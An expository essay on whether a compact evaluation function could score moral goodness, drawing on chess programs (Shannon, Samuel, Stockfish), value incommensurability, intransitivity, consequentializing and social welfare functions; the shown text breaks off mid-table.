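# Whether a Simple Evaluation Function Can Capture Moral Goodness

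## How chess programs score positions, and the moral question modelled on them

An evaluation function is a rule that takes a description of a state of affairs, or of an option open to someone, and returns a score for comparing it with others. Chess programs use such rules because no computer can follow every possible continuation of a game to its end. Instead, a program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a formula that approximates how good they are. Governments do something similar when they judge policies by growth, employment and a few other indicators. The corresponding question in ethics is whether a formula short enough to write down could score actions or outcomes by their moral goodness, or at least score them accurately enough to guide choices.

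The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk to a conference on effective altruism in Oxford, put the question by showing three formulas one above the other:

Eval(chess) = (c₁ × material) + (c₂ × mobility) + (c₃ × king safety) + (c₄ × centre control) + …

Eval(public policy) = (c₁ × GDP) + (c₂ × employment) + (c₃ × equality) + (c₄ × environment) + …

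Eval(moral goodness) = ?

Each *c* is a weight, the amount one unit of its term adds to the total. Material means the pieces a side still has, and mobility means its freedom to move them. Bostrom gave no values for the weights in either formula, and both formulas end in an ellipsis.

Bostrom cautioned that whatever economists write on the right-hand side of the policy formula might not be what moral goodness fundamentally is. People know, or think they know, that these things tend to be good, and the sum is a "useful approximation of true value" that a decision-maker can handle. (He called it a social welfare function, using the term more loosely than economists, who mean a rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the individuals in them.) He then asked whether anything similar exists for moral goodness, since working out the best action from scratch each time looks difficult or impossible.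 His own rule of thumb, Maxipok, answers a narrower version of the question, with utilitarianism in place of moral goodness.

The chess formula is the only one of the three with a known standard of success, and programmers have spent decades finding out how well it meets that standard and where it fails.

### Why chess needs an approximate score

Chess has no element of chance and no hidden information. Shannon (1950) explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that every position is therefore a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. An exact evaluation function f(P) would return +1 for a won position P, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. A program with that function could try each legal move, evaluate the resulting position and play a move with the highest value, without looking further ahead.

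In principle, anyone can compute the exact value of a position by listing every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon estimated how long this would take. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side opens roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game lasts about 40 moves a side, which makes 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that calculated one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, because there are about 10⁴³ positions.

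Some games avoid this problem. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. To tell who can win, one writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 become 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move is in a losing position. This rule takes only a few lines to state and has no exceptions, so a criterion can be both short and exact for some subjects, even where the number of possible games is large.

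Shannon knew of no such rule for chess and thought there probably never would be one, because the rules of the game are so arbitrary and complicated. He built an approximate function instead, out of the maxims that players teach one another:

| What the program counts for each side | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queens | 9 |
| Rooks | 5 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 |
| Pawns | 1 |
| Weak pawns (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
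| Legal moves available | 0.1 |

For each line, the program subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by the weight, then adds the results to get the score. Shannon left the list open because many other terms belonged on it. Suppose White is a knight ahead but has two more weak pawns than Black and eight fewer legal moves. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.8 = +1.2, so White's advantage is worth a little more than a pawn.

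Shannon offered the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates. He valued the king at 200 so that checkmate would outweigh everything else, and any sufficiently large number would have worked. The maxims behind the terms were generalisations from many games and had "a kind of statistical validity", but he thought a determined player could probably find a counterexample to any of them.

The exact function has three values, while the approximate score runs almost continuously from very bad to very good. Shannon defended this difference by pointing to players' mistakes. For players who never err, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one, and he imagined a game between two of them: they sit down, draw colours, look at the pieces, and then one resigns or offers a draw. For players who do err, being a queen ahead is an easy win and being a pawn ahead is a hard one. A graded score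 reflects this difference in difficulty, which would disappear if the players never erred. Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* accordingly describes the score as an estimate of the chances of winning.

### Looking ahead, and where to stop

Scoring single positions does not settle which move to play, because the opponent replies. The minimax procedure assumes that Black will always choose the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's smallest example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which leaves nine positions to score. In the table below, the right-hand column gives Shannon's values, and the other scores are illustrative.

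| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +9 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +3 | −6 |

Move B can lead to the highest-scoring position, worth +9, but only if Black makes the reply that allows it. Black would instead choose the reply that leaves −7. White therefore plays A, which guarantees at least +1. To look further ahead, the program starts from the last positions it considers and works back, taking the lowest score where Black is to move and the highest where White is.

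The result depends on the scores of the positions where the search stops, and those scores are badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen takes Black's and the search stops there, the formula credits White with nine points that Black will recover on the next move. Shannon therefore proposed applying the formula only to quiet, or "quiescent", positions. He sketched a second function, g(P), which returns 1 if a piece is attacked by one of lower value or by more pieces than defend it, or if certain checks are possible, and 0 otherwise. The program follows each line until g(P) reaches 0, going at least two moves deep and never more than about ten.

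A search for quiet positions can still fail. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described errors that arise from the interaction between the score and the rule for ending the search, and named them the horizon effect. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), gives an example. A black pawn attacks White's bishop, and if the bishop retreats, a further pawn advance traps it. The program, playing White, searches three half-moves ahead (White, Black, White) and then checks only for captures. It finds that retreating loses the bishop, so it tries other moves, including a pawn push that attacks a black knight. Black's best answer is to take the pawn, the bishop retreats on the third half-move, and the search ends. No capture wins the bishop at that moment, so the program scores it as safe and plays the pawn push. Black can still trap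 the bishop a move later, and White is now a pawn down. On the next turn the program may well give up a rook for a bishop for the same reason. Berliner had seen programs continue in this way for five or six moves, until a side that was well ahead was hopelessly behind.

Berliner also described the opposite error, in which the program uses up an advantage too early because its score leaves out gains beyond the horizon. In one of his positions, White can advance a pawn at once, and Black must give up a knight to stop it. If White made two bishop moves first, Black could not stop the pawn from becoming a queen. Programmers of the time extended promising lines by two half-moves, which exposed threats one move long but missed longer ones. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon would not solve the problem. He wanted the program to check more thoroughly that a position was settled before scoring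 it.

Bostrom's talk contains a moral counterpart of the unsettled position. Its main subject was the "crucial consideration", one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts, and he showed how a series of these can reverse a conclusion repeatedly. In one example, a citizen should vote to help the better candidate win. But one vote almost never decides an election, so the citizen should stay at home. But millions of lives depend on the result, so even a chance of one in several million is worth the trip. But if the election is close, either the candidates are about equally good or voters are poor judges of them, so the trip is pointless after all. Someone who stops partway through has a verdict that the next argument reverses. One of the partial remedies on Bostrom's slides, quiescence search, comes from chess. In his version, one assumes that a new argument changes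 the expected value of a plan by less than it first appears to. The analogy is incomplete because Bostrom had no test for whether an argument had settled, not even a crude one like Shannon's test for a quiet position. He also saw no reason to think that his chains of argument ended where he had stopped.

### Correcting the weights

Shannon took his weights from chess lore and his own guesses, and suggested settling them by experiment. Arthur Samuel, writing in the *IBM Journal* in 1959, did this for checkers. His program scored positions with a weighted sum, as Shannon's did, but it selected its own terms and adjusted their weights. It used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 and kept the other 22 in reserve.

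The adjustment relies on lookahead. The further a program searches, the less it matters that its formula is crude, so a score backed up from several moves ahead is more trustworthy than a direct score of the current position and can be used to correct it. After each move, the program compared the score it had given the position a turn earlier with the score that minimax now returned from further ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta meant that the earlier score was too low and that the terms that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight, while a negative delta meant they needed less. The program made these changes gradually by keeping a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of delta, and it replaced terms whose correlation stayed low.

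Samuel saw a gap in this reasoning. Scores can agree with one another and still have nothing to do with winning. A formula that merely counted the squares on the board would return the same number throughout the game, so delta would always be zero and the program would play no better. Samuel therefore fixed one term by hand, the advantage in pieces, and did not let the learning procedure change it. He noted that if he had given that term the wrong sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

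To test the weights, Samuel set two versions of the program against each other. Alpha revised its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. When Alpha had lost some number of times, usually three, the program set its heaviest weight to zero, to move it away from a formula that small changes could not improve. In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its weights swung erratically. After repairs, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6 in a second series, and by the thirteenth or fourteenth game play had shown that many of its terms had started with the wrong sign. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable and that he had played too few games to show that the procedure would always settle on the best weights. He also reported that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours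 of play to beat the person who had programmed it.

Hand-built sums stayed in use in chess for about seventy years. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, reproduces for students a middle-game formula from Stockfish, a leading free chess program. It adds up ten terms and a final correction, most of them a quantity for White minus the same quantity for Black, as in Shannon. In 2020 the developers tried a neural network in its place. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 fast games in which the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. The developers dropped the hand-built formula with version 16.1. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* describes it as probably the best of its class, but no longer important for the program's strength. For version 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, with scores from a network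 belonging to another engine, Leela. The program still searches ahead, and the network only scores the positions at the end of the search. The best available approximation to the value of a chess position is no longer a compact formula, although for decades a compact formula was good enough to play well.

### From chess to goodness

The chess score works because it has a defined target, takes little computation and can be checked against recorded results. Samuel chose a board game for related reasons. He wanted an activity with a definite goal, fixed and known rules, and existing knowledge against which to test progress. He said that many economically important problems lack such rules.

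The target in chess is the result of the game. Players disagree about openings and the worth of a bishop, but they all agree that checkmate wins. In ethics, people dispute what counts as a good outcome, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett has objected that life contains no checkmate. Public policy falls between the two, because statisticians can measure GDP and employment but no rule fixes what a government should aim for.

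The formula must be quick to compute because a program applies it to a great many positions. Samuel's machine needed 7.5 milliseconds to score one position on sixteen terms. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish now searches over 500 million positions a second. A moral formula would not have to be that fast, but it would have to be easier to apply than the full calculation it replaces, which means tracing all of an action's consequences.

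Game results can settle an argument about weights in chess. Shannon valued the queen at 9, while Bostrom, speaking off the cuff, said "I don't know, 11 or something". Two programs that differ only in that number can play each other thousands of times, and the one with the better number will win more games. No comparable contest can decide how much unemployment a given rise in GDP makes up for. People can observe what a policy did to both, but they need the disputed weights to say which result was better. Samuel's square-counting formula shows the danger of having no outside check. Moral scores assigned early and late might agree perfectly and still track nothing of moral importance.

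These disanalogies do not all bear on the same claim, because Bostrom's question mark covers three separate questions:

- Can a score represent goodness at all?
- Can a compact formula, one with few terms and few exceptions, state exactly what goodness is?
- Can a compact formula approximate goodness well enough to choose by?

In Nim, a score can represent the value of a position, and a short formula gives that value exactly, so no approximation is needed. In chess, a score can also represent a position's value, since win, draw and loss form a simple ranking. Nobody knows a short formula that gives this value exactly, but a short formula can approximate it well enough for good play. So even if goodness has no exact short formula, a useful approximate one could still exist. An exact short formula, in turn, may not help someone decide what to do. A utilitarian might hold that "Do whatever has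 the highest expected value" is exactly right, but Bostrom pointed out that it leaves a person facing a particular choice almost as far from an answer as before.

Moral philosophers draw the same distinction between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an action right whether or not anyone can apply it, and a decision procedure, which is the method an agent actually uses to choose. In chess, Shannon's exact f(P) corresponds to the criterion, and his weighted sum, combined with minimax, corresponds to the decision procedure. Given Bostrom's caveat, the policy formula counts as a decision procedure, and he was asking for something similar for moral goodness.

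The other two questions depend on whether a score can represent goodness at all. An exact formula must state a ranking, and an approximate one must come close to at least a partial ranking. The rules of chess supply that ranking, but in ethics someone has to argue for it.

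## Whether goodness fits on a single scale

Scores can represent a ranking only if it is complete and transitive, as the ordering of numbers is. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. Win, draw and loss in chess meet both conditions, but philosophers have disputed whether goodness meets either. Many also deny that people's duties to one another depend only on a ranking of outcomes.

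### From a ranking to numbers

With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough to put them all on a single scale. Each option gets one point for every option it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is better than B, B ties with C, and D is worst, the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1. This method always works because, whenever A is better than B, transitivity guarantees A every point that B earns, and A also earns a point for itself, which B does not. The scores record only an order, and a weighted sum such as Shannon's needs more than that. The numbers 100, 7, 7 and 2 would represent the same ranking, so the scores don't show how much better A is than B.

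With infinitely many options, it may be impossible to represent a complete and transitive ranking with a score. Varma (1989) complained in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* that finance textbooks overlooked this. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic counterexample in 1954, using a lexical ordering. Lexical orderings work like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Suppose that each outcome (x, y) contains x of one good and y of another, each in any amount from 0 to 1, and that the first good has priority.

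Debreu's proof assumes that some score u represents this ranking and derives a contradiction:

1. For every x, the outcome (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). Every gap between two numbers contains a fraction. Pick one for each x.
2. If x′ is larger than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), because the first good has priority. The gap for x′ therefore lies entirely above the gap for x, and the two fractions differ.
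3. So every number x between 0 and 1 has a fraction of its own. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions: an endless list can include every fraction, and no list can include every number. The score u cannot exist.

The philosopher James Griffin used the term "trumping" for moral views on which no amount of a lesser good outweighs any amount, however small, of a greater one (Andersson and Herlitz 2022, *Value Incommensurability*). A ban on breaking promises, however much welfare is lost by keeping them, is an example. Griffin distinguished trumping from discontinuity, in which enough of the greater good outranks any amount of the lesser, as in John Stuart Mill's view that no quantity of bodily pleasure could equal a sufficient quantity of intellectual pleasure.

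Debreu's result threatens only some of these views, because his proof requires the more important good to vary continuously. A view that puts keeping promises above welfare can still use a single scale, because broken promises come in whole numbers. Let N be the number of broken promises and W the amount of welfare, counted upwards from zero, and score each outcome as W/(1 + W) − N. More welfare always raises the score, but the welfare term never reaches 1, so no gain in welfare can make up for one broken promise. A fixed weight, like Shannon's 200 points for the king, is simpler, but it would fail here because it works only if the other terms can never add up to that weight, and welfare has no upper limit.

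Where the greater good does vary continuously, a pair of scores can replace the single one, with the second breaking ties in the first. Such a rule takes hardly more words to state than a sum. (Varma added that for some rankings not even an endless list of scores will do, but the moral views above are not among them.)

### Options that neither win nor tie

The best-known argument against completeness is the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974 and Chang (2002) developed in *The Possibility of Parity*. Suppose neither of two careers, one as a corporate lawyer and the other as a philosopher, seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but it still does not seem better than the philosophy career. If the original careers had been equally good, with 70 points each, the improved legal career would have scored more than 70 and been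 better than the philosophy career. So the original careers were not equally good, although neither was better, and no pair of numbers can represent that.

Chang answered the objection that one career may really be better and people cannot tell which, using a case where ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. She then tastes a slightly more fragrant tea, which she finds better than the first tea but no better than the coffee. She has tasted all three, so there seems to be nothing left for her to find out. Chang conceded that a sceptic could accept this for tastes and still insist that there are hidden facts about careers or just institutions.

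Chang's other answer does not rely on judgements about particular pairs. A large enough raise would make the legal career better than the philosophical one, and a large enough pay cut would make it worse. Suppose that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary in between, law is neither better nor worse. The two careers cannot be equally good at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a dollar could turn a worse career into a better one, which contradicts the assumption. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which resembles the premise that one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. Chang denied that her argument has the same fault as the one about baldness.

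She also denied that such options are incomparable. Mozart and Michelangelo are both highly creative, and neither seems more creative than the other. She imagined a series of sculptors, each very slightly worse than the one before in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, and so comparable with him. If no small change in one respect can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang called their relation parity, a fourth possibility alongside better, worse and equally good. Parity is as much of an obstacle to a scoring rule as incomparability is. As Rabinowicz notes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, if neither item is better and they are not equally good, one cannot assign them numbers that represent even their order.

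John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, attributes the whole phenomenon to vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some definitely are not, and for those in between it is unsettled whether they are redder. On Broome's account, a vague word can be made precise in many permissible ways, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. "Better career" would be vague in the same way.

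Suppose, for example, that a career's score is its interest rating plus *c* times its salary in thousands of dollars, and that any value of *c* from 0.5 to 1 is a permissible way to make "better" precise. Philosophy has an interest rating of 70 and a salary of $60,000, while law has an interest rating of 40 and a salary that varies.

| Lawyer's salary | Law scores higher when *c* is above | Share of permissible values that favour law |
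|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 1.00 | none |
| $100,000 | 0.75 | half |
| $101,000 | 0.73 | just over half |
| $110,000 | 0.60 | four fifths |
| Over $120,000 | below 0.50 | all |

At $100,000, some permissible values rank law above philosophy and others don't. A raise of $1,000 barely changes that, although all of them rank law at the higher salary above law at the lower one. The example reproduces Chang's judgements without a fourth relation. It also illustrates Broome's argument that vagueness explains why law gradually improves relative to philosophy as the salary rises, since more and more of the permissible values rank law higher. If there were a zone in which law was definitely neither better, worse nor equal, nothing in the comparison would seem to change as the salary rose through it.

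Broome's older argument has not lasted as well. It relied on a "collapsing principle": if philosophy is definitely not better than law, but it is unsettled whether law is better than philosophy, then law is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for holidays and does not otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not the better destination, and it is unsettled whether France is. The principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large, but France is only a borderline case. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, though he still thinks it may hold in common cases. A practical doubt about his account is that agreeing to call law the better career would not help anyone choose a career, whereas people can settle whether to call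 a patch of colour red by agreeing on a usage.

Both camps can replace the single evaluation function with a set of functions and say that one option is better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. This produces a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. Broome would treat the functions as ways of making a vague word precise, while a defender of parity could treat them as different preferences that a reasonable person may have.

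Someone who follows a partial ranking can end up worse off after several choices. A person with the legal career at $101,000 may swap it for philosophy, since the functions disagree about that pair, and may later swap philosophy for the legal career at $100,000. Each swap looks permissible, but together they leave the person in the same career with $1,000 less. Keeping to one value of *c* avoids this loss and never leads to an option that all the functions rank below an available alternative, though another value would have done as well. Incompleteness is therefore a serious obstacle to a formula that states exactly what goodness is, but a much smaller one to a formula for making choices.

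### Whether "better than" can run in a circle

Some comparisons are not transitive. A majority of voters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a fact that lies behind Kenneth Arrow's theorem on social choice. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that "better than" is not transitive either. Rachels's dissertation, *Hedonic Value* (1998), has one counterexample built on headaches and another on long periods of pain. The argument about pain, as *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox* sets it out, has three premises:

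- Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
- A spectrum of distinguishable experiences runs from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
- Mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

Suppose pain intensity runs from 100 for agony to 1 for a faint itch. The sequence starts with a year of agony, and each step lowers the intensity by 1 and doubles the duration. The last two columns of the table show two possible measures of how bad each pain is.

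| Pain | Intensity | Years | Intensity × years | Intensity × years/(years + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2nd | 99 | 2 | 198 | 66 |
| 3rd | 98 | 4 | 392 | 78.4 |
| 7th | 94 | 64 | 6,016 | 92.6 |
| 8th | 93 | 128 | 11,904 | 92.3 |
| 100th | 1 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | about 6 × 10²⁹ | 1 |

The first premise implies that the first pain is better than the second, the second better than the third, and so on down to the hundredth. If "better than" is transitive, the first pain, a year of agony, is better than the hundredth, the immensely long itch. But the itch is better according to the third premise. No scores can satisfy all these comparisons, because the first pain would have to score both above and below the hundredth. The same pattern occurs in population ethics, with numbers of people in place of years.

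Both measures in the table are transitive, since each is a number, but each violates one of the premises. Multiplying intensity by years makes the itch far worse than the agony, which contradicts the third premise. The other measure limits how bad a pain can become through duration alone, so the itch never measures more than 1. But it violates the first premise, because a pain of intensity 94 that lasts 93 years measures exactly 93, while a pain of intensity 93 stays below 93 however long it lasts.

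Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003) argued in *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox* that people with transitive preferences could accept all of Rachels and Temkin's assumptions. The measure with a ceiling shows how this is possible if the drops in intensity can be arbitrarily small. For any pain, there is then a slightly milder one that is worse if it lasts long enough. But the series starts at a badness of 50, which a pain of intensity 50 or less can never exceed. The drops therefore have to keep shrinking, and the series never gets near a mild itch, much as Achilles in Zeno's paradox keeps gaining on the tortoise without catching it. The defence works only against a series with endlessly shrinking steps. If the series has a hundred steps of fixed size, the conflict returns, and one has to reject either a premise or transitivity.

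Two papers give reasons to reject one of the argument's premises. Voorhoeve, in *Heuristics and Biases in a Purported Counter-example*, traces the judgements to a mental shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by the other. Neighbouring pains have nearly the same intensity, so people compare them by duration. The agony and the itch differ so much in intensity that people ignore duration. If people judge this way, their judgements would form a circle whether or not goodness itself is circular. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, varied the argument by combining good and bad experiences. In his versions, anyone who keeps the premises and gives up transitivity must conclude that something good is worse than something that is not good, which he considers impossible.

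Someone who acted on this circular ranking would also lose money. She would pay a dollar to move from the itch to the 99th pain, another to move to the 98th, and so on up to the year of agony, and then a dollar to return to the itch. She would be back where she began, with a hundred dollars less.

Temkin's explanation of how a circle could arise is more worrying for evaluation functions than the example itself. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, contrasts two views of what makes outcomes good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter can change with the alternative, so duration matters when comparing pains of similar intensity but hardly at all when comparing agony with an itch. An evaluation function scores each outcome by itself, so using one assumes the Internal Aspects View.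 Temkin's case for the Essentially Comparative View rests on judgements like those that Voorhoeve explains away, and the evidence for circles in goodness is weaker than the evidence for gaps in it.

### Scoring duties and rights

Many duties seem to concern what a person does, whatever the total result. Suppose Ann can prevent other people from killing five innocent people only by killing one innocent person herself. Many people think she must not. Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of good results, and distinguished them from the goal of reducing the total number of violations. A score that counts only killings as bad gives −1 if Ann kills and −5 if she refuses, so by that score she should kill. A heavier penalty for each killing does not change the ranking, because it multiplies both numbers by the same amount.

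A shared score could also take account of motives by counting a killing done to prevent other killings as six ordinary ones. Ann would then score −6 for killing and −5 for refusing. But if each of the five killers mistakenly believes that he too is preventing deaths, their killings also count as six each. The scores become −6 for killing and −30 for refusing, so by this measure Ann should kill. Some philosophers still look for an answer in shared values, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* cites Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya as examples.

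In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues more generally that a shared score cannot capture side constraints. Two outcomes might differ only in who violates a right, with Ann doing so in the first and Ben in the second. If each must avoid violating rights personally, Ann ought to choose the second outcome and Ben the first. A single score would then have to rank each outcome above the other, which is impossible. Brown admits that the argument might not hold if no two people could ever face a choice between exactly the same possible worlds.

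Giving each person a separate score removes the difficulty. On Ann's score, each killing she commits counts for −10 and each killing by someone else counts for −1. Killing one person to prevent five killings by others would lower her score by 10, while refusing would lower it by 5, so she should refuse. Ben's score works the same way, with his own killings weighted ten times as heavily as other people's. Ann's constraint is not absolute, because she should kill if that would prevent more than ten killings by others.

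Scores may also have to depend on the time. Suppose Ann has planted bombs that will kill five people, and she can stop them only by killing a sixth person now. All the killings would be hers, so the penalty is 50 if she refuses and only 10 if she kills. Anyone who thinks she must still refuse can multiply the penalty for a killing she commits now by a further ten, raising it to 100. For absolute bans, Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a version in which each agent gives infinite disvalue to her own lies. But two lies are then no worse than one. A pair of scores, in which the number of lies is compared first, avoids this problem.

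Consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Philosophers call recasting a rival theory in this form consequentializing. James Dreier's recipe is to take whatever features of actions the rival theory treats as morally relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad feature of the outcome. Portmore (2007) argued in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* that the method works for any plausible theory.

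Philippa Foot traced the appeal of utilitarianism to the thought that nobody can rightly prefer the worse of two states of affairs. Consequentializers hope to keep that thought while rejecting the conclusion that Ann should kill. But a score relative to Ann no longer shows which outcome is better from everyone's point of view, and it ranks an outcome with five killings above one with a single killing. Portmore and others reply that people can have good reason to prefer different things, as when each parent wants their own child to be the one who survives. That seems right about parents, but on this view the score measures what Ann should prefer, and calling that "moral goodness" changes the meaning of the phrase.

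### What no ranking can reproduce

Brown also worked out exactly which theories one shared ranking can reproduce. He defined the good as the one thing that people must maximise to act rightly, so that a theory fits if its right acts are always those with the highest-ranked outcomes. He proved that a theory fits, in choices among finitely many options, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: anyone who faces the same options may choose the same ones.
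- No moral dilemmas: in every situation, at least one option is right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

The case of Ann and Ben violates agent neutrality. Brown allows that one could rank outcomes separately for each person, but he denies that this preserves a single good for everyone to maximise. Only comparisons between Ann's own options affect what she should do, so one could move all her outcomes above or below Ben's without changing any verdict. The verdicts are therefore compatible with more than one combined ranking. This matters little to someone who only wants a rule for choosing, because Ann and Ben can each follow their own scores without comparing them.

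Absolute bans can violate the second condition. If every available act would violate someone's right, and violating a right is always wrong, then every act is wrong. Yet in any finite set of scored options, at least one has the highest score. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which each of three options ranks below another, so that all three are wrong. Such a ranking is not transitive, so scores cannot represent it.

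Dominance excludes theories that permit people to do less than the best. Brown's example is a theory on which an outcome is acceptable if it contains at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. If the available outcomes are 80, 100 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the cut-off falls to 80, so 80 becomes right even though 100 is still available. If the right acts are those with the top score, 80 must score below 100 in the first case and equal to it in the second. Someone who holds this theory can still use a well-being score, but she has to apply a cut-off to it rather than choose the highest.

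Permissions to favour or sacrifice oneself cause a similar problem, and consequentializers have responded by using two scores. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin yourself would relieve the most pain, but giving it away also seems permissible. One theory therefore scores outcomes both by everyone's good and by the good of everyone except the agent, and forbids an act only if some alternative scores higher on both. To permit selfishness as well, another theory replaces the first score with one that gives the agent's welfare ten times the weight of anyone else's. The encyclopedia notes that the number ten looks arbitrary.

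### Scores built to match the verdicts

Even where a score matching a moral theory exists, it may add nothing to the theory. The simplest way to build one is to take the theory's verdicts and rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. A chess player could do the same by giving 1 to the best move in each position and 0 to every other move. That score would be accurate, but the player would already have to know the best move in every position to construct it, and it would be no shorter than a list of those moves. A score for a brief moral rule, such as a ban on lying, may itself be brief, but only because the rule is brief.

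A score built to copy a theory's verdicts does not explain them either. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross objected early in the twentieth century that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong. Deriving the wrongness from a low score gets the explanation backwards. The method also works just as easily in reverse, which is a reason to doubt it. One can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. The verdicts match, but nobody would conclude that utilitarianism is a theory about respect. Hurley (2022), in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, denies that Kantian ethics or Aristotle's virtue ethics can become consequentialist in substance and still give the same verdicts.

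Portmore avoids copying the score from existing verdicts by adjusting judgements about acts and judgements about what people should prefer until they fit together, and he is willing to abandon some verdicts to do so. He also offers an independent reason for Ann's preference, which is that people bear a special responsibility for what they do themselves. The score can therefore conflict with the verdicts it started from, so it does more than relabel them. Critics doubt this explanation. Christopher Howard argues that Ann should refuse because of the value of the person she would kill, and that a preference for keeping her own hands clean is self-indulgent. Defenders can reply that her preference itself comes from the respect she owes her victim. If so, that respect mostly explains why she should refuse, and the score is a record of that conclusion.

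Seth Lazar has a more modest use for such scores. He wants to apply decision theory to duties when people do not know what will happen, without claiming that the scores explain those duties. Suppose that Ann can prevent five killings by an act that has a one-in-five chance of killing a bystander, and that each killing she fails to prevent counts for 1. If a killing she commits counts for 10, the expected badness of acting is 2 and that of refusing is 5, so she should act. If it counts for 30, the expected badness of acting is 6, so she should refuse. Under either weight, she must not kill one person for certain to save five, so that prohibition does not determine which weight she should use.

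## Combining the welfare of different people

Even if each person's welfare fits on a single scale, an evaluation function still has to combine many people's welfare into one verdict. Economists call a rule for doing this a social welfare function. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1955 paper by the economist John Harsanyi, describes the concept's origin. Earlier economists had defined social welfare as the sum of everyone's utility, but followers of Vilfredo Pareto objected to the methods behind that idea. Abram Bergson replaced the sum with an arbitrary function of economic and social variables, and each person chooses its form according to their own ethical or political values. In the version usually credited to Bergson and Paul Samuelson, those variables matter only through their effects on individuals' welfare.

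Bostrom's policy formula adds up GDP, employment, equality and the environment, whereas a social welfare function combines the welfare of individuals. When an unemployed man finds a job, GDP and employment both rise, so the policy formula counts his job twice. A social welfare function counts it once, by how much better off it makes him and other people. It also needs no separate term for equality, because its rule for combining people's welfare can favour the worse off.

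### Four formulas and one example

Most of the debate concerns four rules, in which *w* stands for one person's welfare:

- The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's welfare.
- The prioritarian sum gives a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. A common version adds up w¹⁻ᵍ/(1 − g), where g sets the strength of the priority.
- The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies everyone's welfare together.
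- Leximin compares the worst-off people in two outcomes, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed a rule of this kind, though he applied it to what he called primary goods rather than to welfare.

Suppose outcome A gives Carol 16 and Dan 4, while outcome B gives each of them 9.

| Rule | Score of A (16 and 4) | Score of B (9 and 9) | Better outcome |
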